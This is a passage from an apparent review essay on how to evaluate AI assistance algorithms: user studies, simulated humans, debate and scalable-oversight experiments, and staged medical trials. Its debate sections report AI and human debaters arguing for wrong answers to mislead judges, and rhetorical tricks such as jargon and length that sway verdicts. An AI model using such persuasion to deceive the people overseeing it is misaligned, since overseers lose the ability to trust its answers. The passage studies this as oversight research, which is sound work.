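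Siu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the assumption in Other-Play's training that its partners have also been trained to work with strangers. But human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterward. Some versions of Other-Play use a hint about color to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, a convention nobody would guess without watching many games.

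How much this matters depends on what counts as help. If the only goal is a high score, Other-Play was no worse on average, and the player who scored 70 was mistaken to prefer the other partner. If people also want a partner they can understand, or will stop using one they can't, their preference is part of the result. Simulated players can be used to measure scores with either partner, but not which partner people prefer. The study is too small to rule out a modest difference in scores, and it covers one unusual game in which almost everything depends on reading a partner's intentions.

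It also shows roughly what a user study requires. Payments to participants totaled $350. The researchers' time was a larger burden, since each session took 1.5 to 2.5 hours over a video call and two ethics boards had to approve the plan. A machine-learning laboratory can manage this, though it is a real burden. A study of a robot arm with wheelchair users would cost far more, as would a medical trial with 1,300 people.

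Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests with people are slower and more expensive. They propose that laboratories share platforms for running them and recruit participants through commercial services, as drug companies do for clinical trials. They would use simulated humans for early screening. People also vary, which makes results noisier and harder to reproduce, but ordinary experimental design controls for much of this variation. In the Hanabi study, for example, each person played with both partners, so differences in skill between players largely cancelled out.

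Another objection is that this work belongs to human-computer interaction, a field with its own methods and conferences. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the field's methods don't transfer easily. Questionnaires and trained observers work for one system at a time, but a public leaderboard may receive hundreds of submissions from anonymous teams. Researchers would need to measure trust or understanding from records of what people did, and nobody has yet shown that such measures are valid. Kulveit and colleagues also see open technical problems in training AI systems with people involved.

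This is a good answer for leaderboards. A paper on a single assistance algorithm has an easier problem, because its authors can use existing methods unchanged. Siu and colleagues took most of their questions from earlier research on human-robot teamwork, and their study appeared at NeurIPS. Machine-learning researchers can reasonably leave such studies to specialists, but then the claim about people has to wait until the specialists have tested it.

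*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a later study of Hanabi, first had a range of AI players play with one another and then ran an experiment with 241 people. Its abstract reports that the score a person achieved with a partner predicted their preference less well than some measures taken from games between AI players, including how varied a partner's actions were. Tests without people can therefore provide useful information about what people will like, but it took an experiment with people to show which measures do so and that the obvious one, the score, was a poor choice.

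### The most accurate adviser

Advocates of testing with people often cite a third work, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which reaches its conclusion without any participants. It considers a program that advises a person on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan. The program gives a recommendation and a confidence level. The person either accepts the recommendation or works out the answer independently, which takes effort.

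A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses m points. Working out the answer costs c points and gives the right result with probability a. If the program's confidence is p, then on average

accepting earns p − (1 − p)m

solving earns a − (1 − a)m − c

A person who believes the stated confidence and wants the most points will therefore accept when p is at least a − c/(1 + m). If the person is always right when they do the work (a = 1), and loses half a point for the effort and one point for a mistake, they will accept whenever the program is at least 75 percent confident.

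A made-up example with 100 cases shows why the more accurate program can be the worse adviser.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases above 75% confidence | 50, all correct | 80, of which 76 correct |
| Cases below 75% confidence | 50, of which 37 correct | 20, of which 10 correct |
| Accuracy of the program alone | 87% | 86% |
| Points for person and program together | 50 + 25 = 75 | 72 + 10 = 82 |

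The person does the low-confidence cases anyway, so A's better performance on them is wasted. B leaves the person less to do, and this outweighs its four confident mistakes. Without either program, the person would earn 50 points.

This part of the work is theory. It shows that you can't tell which program is the better adviser from accuracy alone, because the answer also depends on which cases the person will hand over. One consistent example is enough to establish this, so this part needs no participants.

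Bansal and colleagues then trained programs to maximize the pair's expected points and compared them with programs trained, as usual, for accuracy. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in the hospital). Even on the real datasets, the decision-maker was the formula above rather than a person. They tested two types of program on each dataset, for a total of 12 comparisons.

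Expected points, which weight each recommendation by the program's own confidence, rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also counted the points that the recommendations would have earned given the recorded outcomes. By that count, the new programs did worse in 9 of the 12, including all eight that used real data. On one of the credit datasets, the new program learned to have low confidence in every recommendation, which left all the work to the person.

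The method therefore had trouble even with a perfectly rational simulated human, and it would have more with real people. Bansal and colleagues point out that users may combine the program's advice with their own reasoning, whereas in the model they must choose one or the other. They add that users may change how they use the program as they learn, and they call tests with human subjects "an important next step".

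A rule that every paper must include a user study would have kept this work from being published, even though its theoretical point is one of the better reasons to evaluate people and AI together. The same rule would have excluded the off-switch proof and the impossibility result of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. In each case, a user study would have added expense without affecting whether the theorem was true.

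### Two versions of the demand

The demand for user studies has a strong version, that every paper on an assistance algorithm needs one, and a weaker version, that every claim of benefit to people needs one. None of the advocates above holds the strong version. Haupt and Brynjolfsson say only that the field should use centaur evaluations more. Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests that involve only the model. They say that not every new version of a model needs real participants, and would reserve them mainly for systems close to deployment. Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Oxford trial, compares chatbots with new medicines and asks for rigorous testing with real users before the public relies on them. That requirement applies to deployment, so researchers could still publish without a user study.

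These positions are close to the weaker demand, though none states it in exactly those terms. Kulveit and colleagues come closest, saying that evaluation with real participants is necessary for full validity.

One practical advantage of the strong version is that a reviewer can apply it without arguing over what a paper claims. "Our assistant helps the user" might describe a result about people or about a program that the paper calls the user. A flat rule avoids this dispute, but it would also encourage authors to add a quick study with a few colleagues just to get past review. Greenberg and Buxton complained of a similar effect in their own field.

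The weaker version leaves room for theory and simulation, and mostly changes how authors describe their results. For example, the block-moving grid supports a claim about one scripted program, but not the claim that people reach their goals more often. Even a study with people may not support a claim of benefit. Siu and colleagues' comparison of two partners can't show that either one helps, and neither can the comparison of two copilots in the landing game.

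Careful wording matters because results lose their qualifications as other researchers cite them. Kulveit and colleagues list the work by Bansal and colleagues among "empirical studies" and say it shows that greater accuracy can make a team worse because people struggle to predict complex models. But Bansal and colleagues observed no people. Their calculations use a simulated human that doesn't have this difficulty, since it trusts the program's stated confidence completely. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the Hanabi study as an example of creative breakthroughs between people and AI, although most of its participants disliked the more advanced partner. If researchers arguing for more evidence from people can misread a result about a simulated human, a hospital or company deciding whether to buy an assistant could easily do the same.

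## The case for studying people before building the algorithm

Researchers can study assistance before they have an algorithm. They can have a person act as the assistant, watch how others respond to the help, and only then decide what to automate. Those who prefer this order want to discover a mistaken model of how people behave before designers spend years building on it.

### A hidden person in place of the machine

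In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a participant uses an interface they believe is automatic while another person, the wizard, secretly operates it. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) traces the name to Kelley, who in 1983 used the method to simulate a calendar that people could operate in ordinary language. Other researchers later extended the method to gestures and face recognition.

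The wizard stays hidden because people talk to machines differently than to each other. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues with a Virtual Assistant* (2021) explains that the aim is to collect conversations without the niceties people show one another. The transcripts show what users ask for and how they phrase it, so designers have something close to a specification before they build the system.

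Researchers can also learn from the wizard. *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017) describes a project on remote conversation with a robot. In earlier pilot trials, a single wizard struggled to handle both the dialogue and the robot's movements, so the researchers split the job between two people. They learned this without automating either task. Such projects can later replace the wizards with software one function at a time.

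A study of this kind could test the 2016 assistance games paper's prediction that experienced users will teach the robot. In the house-building game, an experienced player could control the helper while participants believed it was a program. Researchers could then count how often participants placed a block mainly to signal their plan.

However, the result would depend on the wizard. An experienced player picks up hints that a program would miss, and people may give more hints to a helper who responds to them. Researchers can reduce this problem by making the wizard follow strict rules, but to write those rules they must already have a fairly good idea of how the program will behave.

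### Debate and its judge

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued for studying people first. Many methods for making AI systems do what people want use human judgments as training data, so the methods work only if the judgments are good. In 2019, AI systems could not yet sustain a serious argument in ordinary language, and safety researchers often worked with video games and simple grid worlds. Irving and Askell expected some human weaknesses to appear only in realistic discussions. They proposed starting experiments immediately, with people playing every role, including the AI's. They describe this as a variant of the Wizard of Oz method in which participants know that a person is playing the AI.

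Their main example was debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question that a person can't answer unaided, then take turns making short statements, and the person decides who won. Developers train both systems to win. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

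The theoretical argument replaces the person with a program H that reads a question q and some statements and outputs yes or no. H must be fast, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The range of questions that this judge can settle grows with the amount of debate:

- With no help, it settles the questions it can compute itself, a class called P.
- If one system supplies evidence x, it settles questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is yes". This class is NP.
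- If an opponent may reply with y, it settles questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is yes".
- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are among the first 2^20 numbers (about a million) and how many of them are in the lower half. The judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If Alice's total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then divides it in the same way. After 20 divisions, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done a little arithmetic and one check instead of a million. If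 Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

The proof assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge applies H without error. A human judge may be swayed by a confident tone, or may already believe a false statement and reject every argument against it. Irving and colleagues raised this last problem themselves. They suggested that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits the method, but they left open whether people are above that threshold.

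Their own experiment couldn't answer this because the judge was another program. It had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and got 59.4 percent right when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. That fell to 74.4 percent when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

Irving and Askell therefore wanted tests with human judges. They listed what a good test question needs: the experimenter knows the answer but the judge doesn't, the wrong answer is plausible, the debaters know more than the judge, and the judge can check a few facts. Human debaters who lie must also not give themselves away in ways an AI wouldn't. In an informal game about a hidden picture of a cat or dog, the honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details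 as possible, since people find it hard to invent details that quickly.

They also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson who sat through the debate believed the liar because he or she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Two debates on different questions can't show that the new rule caused the improvement, but they revealed a problem that the proof leaves out by assuming that H never misunderstands a question.

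### Experiments with human judges

Larger experiments followed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Fourteen experienced writers argued for the answers and supported them with short quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story.

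For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. On these, the workers were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone. Adding the quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3 percent, but adding the arguments as well did not improve it further (71.7 percent). In a later survey, about a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

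One possible reason was that the opposing writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals, kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges answered 74.8 percent of questions correctly without arguments and 72.2 percent with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

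In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed more of the format. Their judges could not see the story at all, but they could question the debaters and choose when to stop. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 belonged to New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50 percent chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. They also ran both formats with the language model GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

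| Judges' accuracy | Human experts | GPT-4 as the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |

With human experts, debate was significantly better than consultancy (p = 0.04), while the difference with GPT-4 was too small to count as evidence either way. The human result is somewhat fragile because six participants were members of the research team, and the team introduced consultancy several months after the debates had begun. Michael and colleagues also asked which kind of expert help is better for someone who can't look at the source, whereas Parrish and colleagues asked in their 2022 experiments whether arguments help someone who can look at it briefly.

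*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden story and used language models as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This was encouraging, because more persuasive debaters might have misled judges more often.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) replaced the human judges as well, using weaker language models to judge questions about mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. But when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. The experiment covered far more kinds of question than the earlier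 ones, but it left out the human judge, whose reliability was the main uncertainty in the 2018 argument.

Later experiments suggest that the choice of judge affects the result. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9 percent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. After debate, language models prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent accuracy and the human judges reached 70.1 percent, so testing only the models would have overestimated how well people judge.

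*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap went in a different direction. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not improve it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant.

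The human judges did improve, but only modestly. Guessing between two answers would give 50 percent accuracy, and the 507 judges were spread over five experiments, so 57.6 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges hadn't seen debated. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but with p = 1.0, the increase doesn't statistically support the claim. Their best result came from combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

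*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested the judge's weaknesses directly. Its 369 participants each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as extra length, technical jargon or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one language-model judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

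Judges were also right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This gap may overstate the effect of speaking order. The study used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so the honest side may have gone first in the easier ones. The effect of the rhetorical devices is better evidence, because Liu and colleagues tried them on both sides of every story. It shows that people depart from the 2018 model, in which debaters gain nothing from rhetoric because perfect play already gives the right verdict.

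### Non-experts supervising a model that experts can check

Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor can't reliably check alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes a general way to test such proposals. The method, which Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021, is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

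The non-experts understand the task but lack the skill or knowledge to do it reliably. They use the oversight method being tested to try to get good work out of the model, making as many attempts as they need. The experts take no part until the end, when they review the model's behavior and compare it with that of a model they have carefully supervised themselves. If the non-experts' model does nearly as well, the method has made up for most of their missing expertise. The experiment imitates a future in which AI systems know more than any available expert, but in the experiment, experts can still grade the results.

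Bowman and colleagues started with a simpler version in which participants could consult the model but not retrain it. People who consulted the model did better than either the model or people alone, both on exam questions and on the kind of story questions that Parrish and colleagues used. This synergy did not appear in the medical-chatbot trial.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two harder tests, on subjects in which participants were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model didn't. Neither showing people opposing arguments nor having the model guide their research gave an overall advantage over letting them consult the model freely. A person with no extra knowledge can improve on the model only by noticing when it is wrong, and neither method made people better at that overall.

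The approach also suits tasks without a single right answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software but can't fully describe what they need or check the finished product. Experts judge how closely the model's written plan matches the user's intent.

### Whether the results apply to stronger systems

The obvious objection is that the AI in these experiments is either a person or a current model, and a stronger system may behave unlike both. Irving and Askell call this problem fundamental, and their greatest worry was that an experiment would make an unsafe method look safe. Human debaters may lie badly because they dislike lying or have had little practice, so honesty could win for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. Michael and colleagues add that there might be a dishonest strategy that none of their debaters found.

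Some evidence suggests that people were still the better stand-ins in 2023. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 was so poor at this that judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent). An experiment with GPT-4 alone would not have shown how often a skilled liar can deceive a judge in consultancy, or the advantage of debate, which appeared only with skilled debaters. Waiting for better models would have delayed both findings.

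Irving and Askell's main reply is that "the algorithms may change; humans will not." This is convincing for human weaknesses. If jargon sways judges today, a future system could use it too, and could probably find better tricks. The reply is less convincing for human strengths, because a judge's accuracy depends on the arguments they face. Judges reached 84 percent accuracy with student debaters, but we can't infer from that how they would do against a system that had practiced on thousands of judges.

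Irving and Askell also thought a failure would be easier to believe than a success, since they expected these methods to become harder to apply as AI improves. But a failure may be specific to one format. Parrish and colleagues' findings could have led researchers to abandon debate in 2022, a year before a different format gave better results. Greenberg and Buxton's warning about testing ideas too early therefore also applies to experiments on people.

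A more cautious reply is that comparisons between methods may carry over even when accuracy figures don't. Debate did better than consultancy with student debaters in 2023 and with language models in 2025 and 2026, although the judges' final accuracy varied widely. In the 2023 and 2026 experiments, however, the consultant had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. People in the *Confirmation bias* studies could consult a model that was usually right, and opposing arguments gave them no overall advantage. The value of debate therefore depends partly on how often a future system would mislead people if unopposed, which experiments on human judges can't measure.

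## The case for matching the evidence to the claim

The proof about debate and the experiments with human judges addressed different questions, and neither could have replaced the other. On the fourth view, this is normal, because no single order or standard suits all work on assistance, and the evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims.

The view has a clear precedent in research on interpretable models, whose workings or decisions people can understand. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." Researchers in their field would declare that some class of model, such as short lists of rules, was interpretable, and then publish an algorithm that found better models in that class. They assumed that people could understand the results without testing it,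 just as many papers on assistance assume that their model of the human is accurate.

### Three levels and three tiers

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels. In one, application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors using a model's explanations to diagnose patients. This suits researchers who have a particular use in mind. They can shorten the task to save the experts' time, and they should also test how much explanations written by people help.

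In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants can be members of the public, so the experiment costs less and can be larger. This method suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when short of time. A researcher might show participants an explanation and an input, then ask them to predict the model's output.

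In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher measures a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

The block-moving grid is an evaluation without people, and nobody had shown that its scripted person behaves as people do. The only justification left for it is that the method was immature. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't explain how to tell when a method has matured, so researchers could use this justification indefinitely.

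Jonnavittula and Losey's study of a robot arm is human-grounded. It supports a general claim that people can share control with their robot, but a claim about wheelchair users would require testing with wheelchair users. Results from a simplified task can also fail to carry over to a real one, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in the title of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

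Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table for finding out which cheap tests predict useful results. Its rows are real tasks, its columns are methods, and each cell records how well a method worked on a task. Patterns in the table would show which tasks are alike and which features of a method matter. They expect the table to be expensive because filling each cell takes an experiment in a real application.

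Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would first test a model on its own, which is fast and cheap and screens for basic ability. They would then test it with surrogates, or simulated human partners, and revise how the system works with people. Tests with real participants would come last, when a system is close to deployment or when the aim is to establish how well people and AI perform together in a new area.

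Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme separates real tasks from simplified ones but groups all tests without people together. Kulveit and colleagues' scheme separates testing a model alone from testing it with a simulated partner, but groups all tests with people together. Evaluating an assistance algorithm requires both distinctions, because a simulated partner can reveal faults that a standalone test can't, and testing with a student playing a game is different from testing with a patient at home.

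Doshi-Velez and Kim think the claim determines whether a test with people is necessary, while Kulveit and colleagues think it depends mostly on how close the system is to deployment. Suppose a laboratory publishes an early assistant that it has no plans to release, and claims that the assistant helps people. The tiers would let the laboratory put off recruiting participants, but the matching rule would require it to recruit some or withdraw the claim. The matching rule is a better guide to what a paper may claim, while the tiers are more useful for deciding how to spend a research budget.

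### Testing in stages in medicine

Medicine tests new treatments in stages. Early drug trials are small and focus on safety, larger trials then measure benefit, and monitoring continues after approval. AI systems that advise clinicians can follow a similar path. Developers first test the system on stored records, then run it silently in a hospital, where nobody acts on its output. They then run a small live trial in which the advice affects patients' care, followed by a large comparative trial.

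DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline from a group of experts, covers the reporting of small live trials. Researchers who follow it report errors and harms, how users learned to work with the system, when and why users departed from its advice, and any changes made to the system during the trial. Such changes would spoil a large trial, but in a small one they let developers fit the system to its users. A comparison group is optional because a small trial usually can't establish benefit. The purpose of a small trial is to find dangers and practical obstacles before a large one begins. DECIDE-AI covers only reporting, so a trial can follow it and still be badly designed.

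Staging can easily become a habit of perfecting accuracy first and thinking about users later. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, recommends that researchers not wait for proof that a model's predictions are accurate before documenting how clinicians check, override or act on its advice. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots supports this recommendation, since the models identified most conditions on their own but people using them did not.

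Klasnja and colleagues (2011) make a related argument from human-computer interaction in *How to evaluate technologies for health behavior change in HCI research*. They consider technologies that encourage exercise or a healthy diet, and argue that showing a change in people's behavior is often infeasible for a new or early design, and unnecessary for a useful contribution. They recommend testing whether the design's specific strategy works, and studying people's experience in depth. For example, if an app relies on people tracking their own walking, researchers could first find out whether people keep the record and look at it. If they don't, there is little point in a year-long trial of the app's effect on their health.

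Researchers can run the same kind of early test on an assistance algorithm. The house-building assistant is supposed to learn from corrections, so a test with a handful of participants could show whether people correct it and whether it responds as they intended. This would be much weaker evidence of benefit than a comparison with people building alone, but researchers could get it years earlier.

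### Why an assistant is unlike a drug

What researchers learn about a drug's safety in a small trial carries over to a large one because the drug's chemical makeup stays the same, but an AI system may change between trials. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, object to what they call the linear model, in which developers train a system, freeze it and then deploy it. They point out that developers can keep training a language model on its users' reactions, and that instructions and examples in a prompt can change its behavior without retraining.

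Freezing the model solves only part of the problem, because its results also depend on the screen that presents its advice, the habits of the people who use it and which patients arrive. In assistance research, this dependence is often the aim, as the assistant adapts to the person and the person learns what the assistant will do.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using one version of the model throughout a study so that an update doesn't distort the comparison. This gives a clear answer about that version, but developers may have replaced it by the time the results appear, as happened with the medical chatbots.

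Rosenthal and colleagues would let the system change and measure its results continuously, using figures such as how many patients return to the hospital within 30 days. They accept that this may be too risky for surgical robots or for systems that act without human supervision. Without a comparison group, continuous measurement also can't show whether fewer patients returned because of the system, new staff or a mild winter. They do allow for such a group, since a changing system can be one arm of a trial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review that also finds conventional trials too rigid for this technology, treats monitoring a system and estimating its causal effects as separate activities. That seems right, because monitoring can reveal that a benefit has disappeared without showing that the system produced it.

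A theorem still applies after a software update if the new system meets the theorem's assumptions. A user study covers one version with one interface and one group of users, so a major change to any of these is a good reason to run another small trial before relying on the earlier results.

### Four claims about an assistant

Applied to assistance algorithms, the matching rule separates four claims that papers can easily run together.

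| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm optimizes its objective | A proof, or tests against rival algorithms or the best achievable score | Whether meeting the objective helps anyone |
| It helps anyone who fits the human model | A proof under the model's assumptions, or trials with simulated humans across the model's whole range | Whether real people fit the model |
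| It helps these people at this task | A controlled user study that includes people working without the assistant | Whether other people, tasks or versions would give the same result |
| It helps in ordinary use | A comparison among the intended users, pursuing their own goals for long enough to form habits, then monitoring | Whether the benefit will survive later changes |

An algorithm can optimize its objective and still be a nuisance, like the empowerment copilot that hovered instead of letting the player land.

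A claim about anyone who fits the human model is conditional, so data showing that certain people fit the model can extend the claim to them. In the off-switch example, the proof allows a margin of error. If researchers found that a group of users erred much less than the threshold allows, they would have good reason to apply the result to that group, even before anyone built the robot. The guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove is harder to extend this way because it requires the human to follow a set procedure.

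*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for claims based on controlled studies. A claim should state who took part, what task they did, what access to AI they had, how much the outcome changed and with what uncertainty, what the comparison was, and how long the study lasted. It should also say that anything broader needs more evidence. "Twenty people landed more often with the empowerment copilot than with an ordinary one" would fit the template if it included the size of the effect and its uncertainty. "The copilot helps people land" does not fit because it names no comparison.

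Evidence lower in the table takes more resources to gather, but it doesn't replace the evidence above it. A field study could show that an assistant helps in ordinary use without showing whether its algorithm is close to the best possible, which a researcher who wants to improve the algorithm needs to know.

### When a method is ready for people

The schemes above don't specify when an assistant is ready to be tested with real users. Five criteria would make that decision easier to check. Ethics review is already standard in research with people, and attention to harm comes from clinical practice. The requirement that a null result be informative is based on the trial guidelines' warning against studies that are too small. Kulveit and colleagues propose screening with simulated humans, but the requirement that these be varied and sometimes erratic is an inference from failures such as the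 one in the block-moving grid, and the response-time criterion is also an inference.

To meet the criterion on simulated humans, researchers should list the types they will test in advance, preferably with help from someone who didn't design the assistant. The list might include one that changes its goal, one that ignores help, one that repeats itself and one that sometimes acts at random. The assistant passes if none of them does appreciably worse with it than alone and most do better. The list has to come first because no assistant can be expected to help every conceivable program, such as one that always acts against its own goal. Kulveit and colleagues note that language models playing people probably show too little bias, fatigue, emotion and variety. Researchers who use them will therefore have to add erratic behavior deliberately.

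A limit on possible harm should hold however the person behaves. DECIDE-AI asks researchers to describe how they identified and reduced risks to patients. Requiring a definite limit before the first session goes a little further. Simulation alone can't establish that limit. If no injury occurs in 1,000 independent simulated trials, the injury rate in that simulation is probably below 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), but real people may do things that the simulated ones never did. For a robot arm, a better limit is a cap on speed and force, plus a stop button that the software can't override. For a video game, the criterion is easy to meet because the worst outcome may be a wasted hour.

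The assistant must also respond fast enough for the task. If it takes two seconds to choose an action and the person acts twice a second, its help arrives four moves late, and the results reflect the delay as much as the algorithm. Tests with simulated humans can miss this problem because the simulation pauses until the assistant responds. Researchers should measure the slowest responses on the equipment participants will use, since an average can hide long pauses.

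A null result is informative if the study would probably have detected any benefit large enough to matter. For two separate groups of equal size, a common approximation is

people per group = 16 / g²

where g is the smallest effect worth finding. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent level. An effect of 0.5 needs about 64 people in each group, and an effect of 0.2 needs about 400. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a stricter level of 0.5 percent for new causal claims, which raises the 16 to about 27 and the 64 to about 108. Studies in which each person tries every condition usually need fewer people.

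A large user study is not enough if researchers can't tell what failed, as would have been the case with the PPO assistant. An assistant should beat a simple alternative in simulation before it is tested with people, and the user study should record whether participants used the help they received.

Some researchers reject this criterion. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) examines whether AI helps people with little training do laboratory work. After piloting their protocol with volunteers, the researchers concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make little sense for such studies. They prefer to describe in detail how AI changes what people do, partly because regulators are not currently waiting for a yes-or-no answer.

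This is persuasive for a first look at how people use an assistant, and it is consistent with DECIDE-AI, which makes comparison groups optional. It is less persuasive when a hospital has to make a yes-or-no decision about buying a system. The criterion should therefore apply to studies meant to show benefit. A small exploratory study can go ahead without it, as long as nobody later treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the assistant doesn't work.

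Ethics review is the easiest of the five criteria to check, because the responsible board has either approved the study or not. It is also the only one that always applies to studies of people before an assistant exists, such as counting how often people allow a harmful action. Approval doesn't establish that an assistant works or that the study is large enough.

### Whether staging becomes an excuse

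A researcher who leaves user studies for later may never run them. Medicine gives some grounds for this worry. Rosenthal and colleagues cite reviews that found only 41 randomized trials of machine-learning interventions worldwide by 2022 and 86 by 2024, though research on medical AI had been growing for years. They also cite a study of 521 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that more than 40 percent lacked clinical validation data.

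The two figures suggest different problems. The small number of trials could mean that early tests are working, since most models may not deserve a trial, but the counts don't show how many promising systems stalled. The approved devices are more troubling because they had reached patients and were no longer at an early stage. Some tools skip these stages altogether. In a survey of 1,000 British doctors, 20 percent said they used generative AI in their practice, and Rosenthal and colleagues presume that none of those tools had been validated or approved for medical use.

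Matching evidence to claims gives researchers less excuse to postpone user studies. They may stop after a simulation, but they can claim only what it supports, however many years pass. The rule has less force once a system is in use, because a company can sell an assistant without claiming anything precise about it. The decision to rely on the system then needs its own evidence, whatever the original paper claimed.

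Researchers who postpone a user study could also state in advance what result would justify running one, such as success with a fixed list of simulated humans, and who would have to take part. Other researchers could then see whether the condition had been met and run the study themselves. Without such a condition, readers can't tell whether a method described as "not yet mature" needs another year of work or whether its developers never intend to test it. Researchers can check the record to see how often promised user studies follow. If they often don't, reviewers would have reason to give such promises little weight.

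## How well simulated humans predict real ones

Advocates of all four positions accept simulated humans for some purpose, if only to screen an assistant before people try it. The more closely the results match those from real people, the more they can be trusted. Since 2019, researchers have checked the match by running the same test with simulated and real humans.

### Partners in a cooking game

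*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early comparison. It introduced a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Two players on a small grid put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both earn the same points. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

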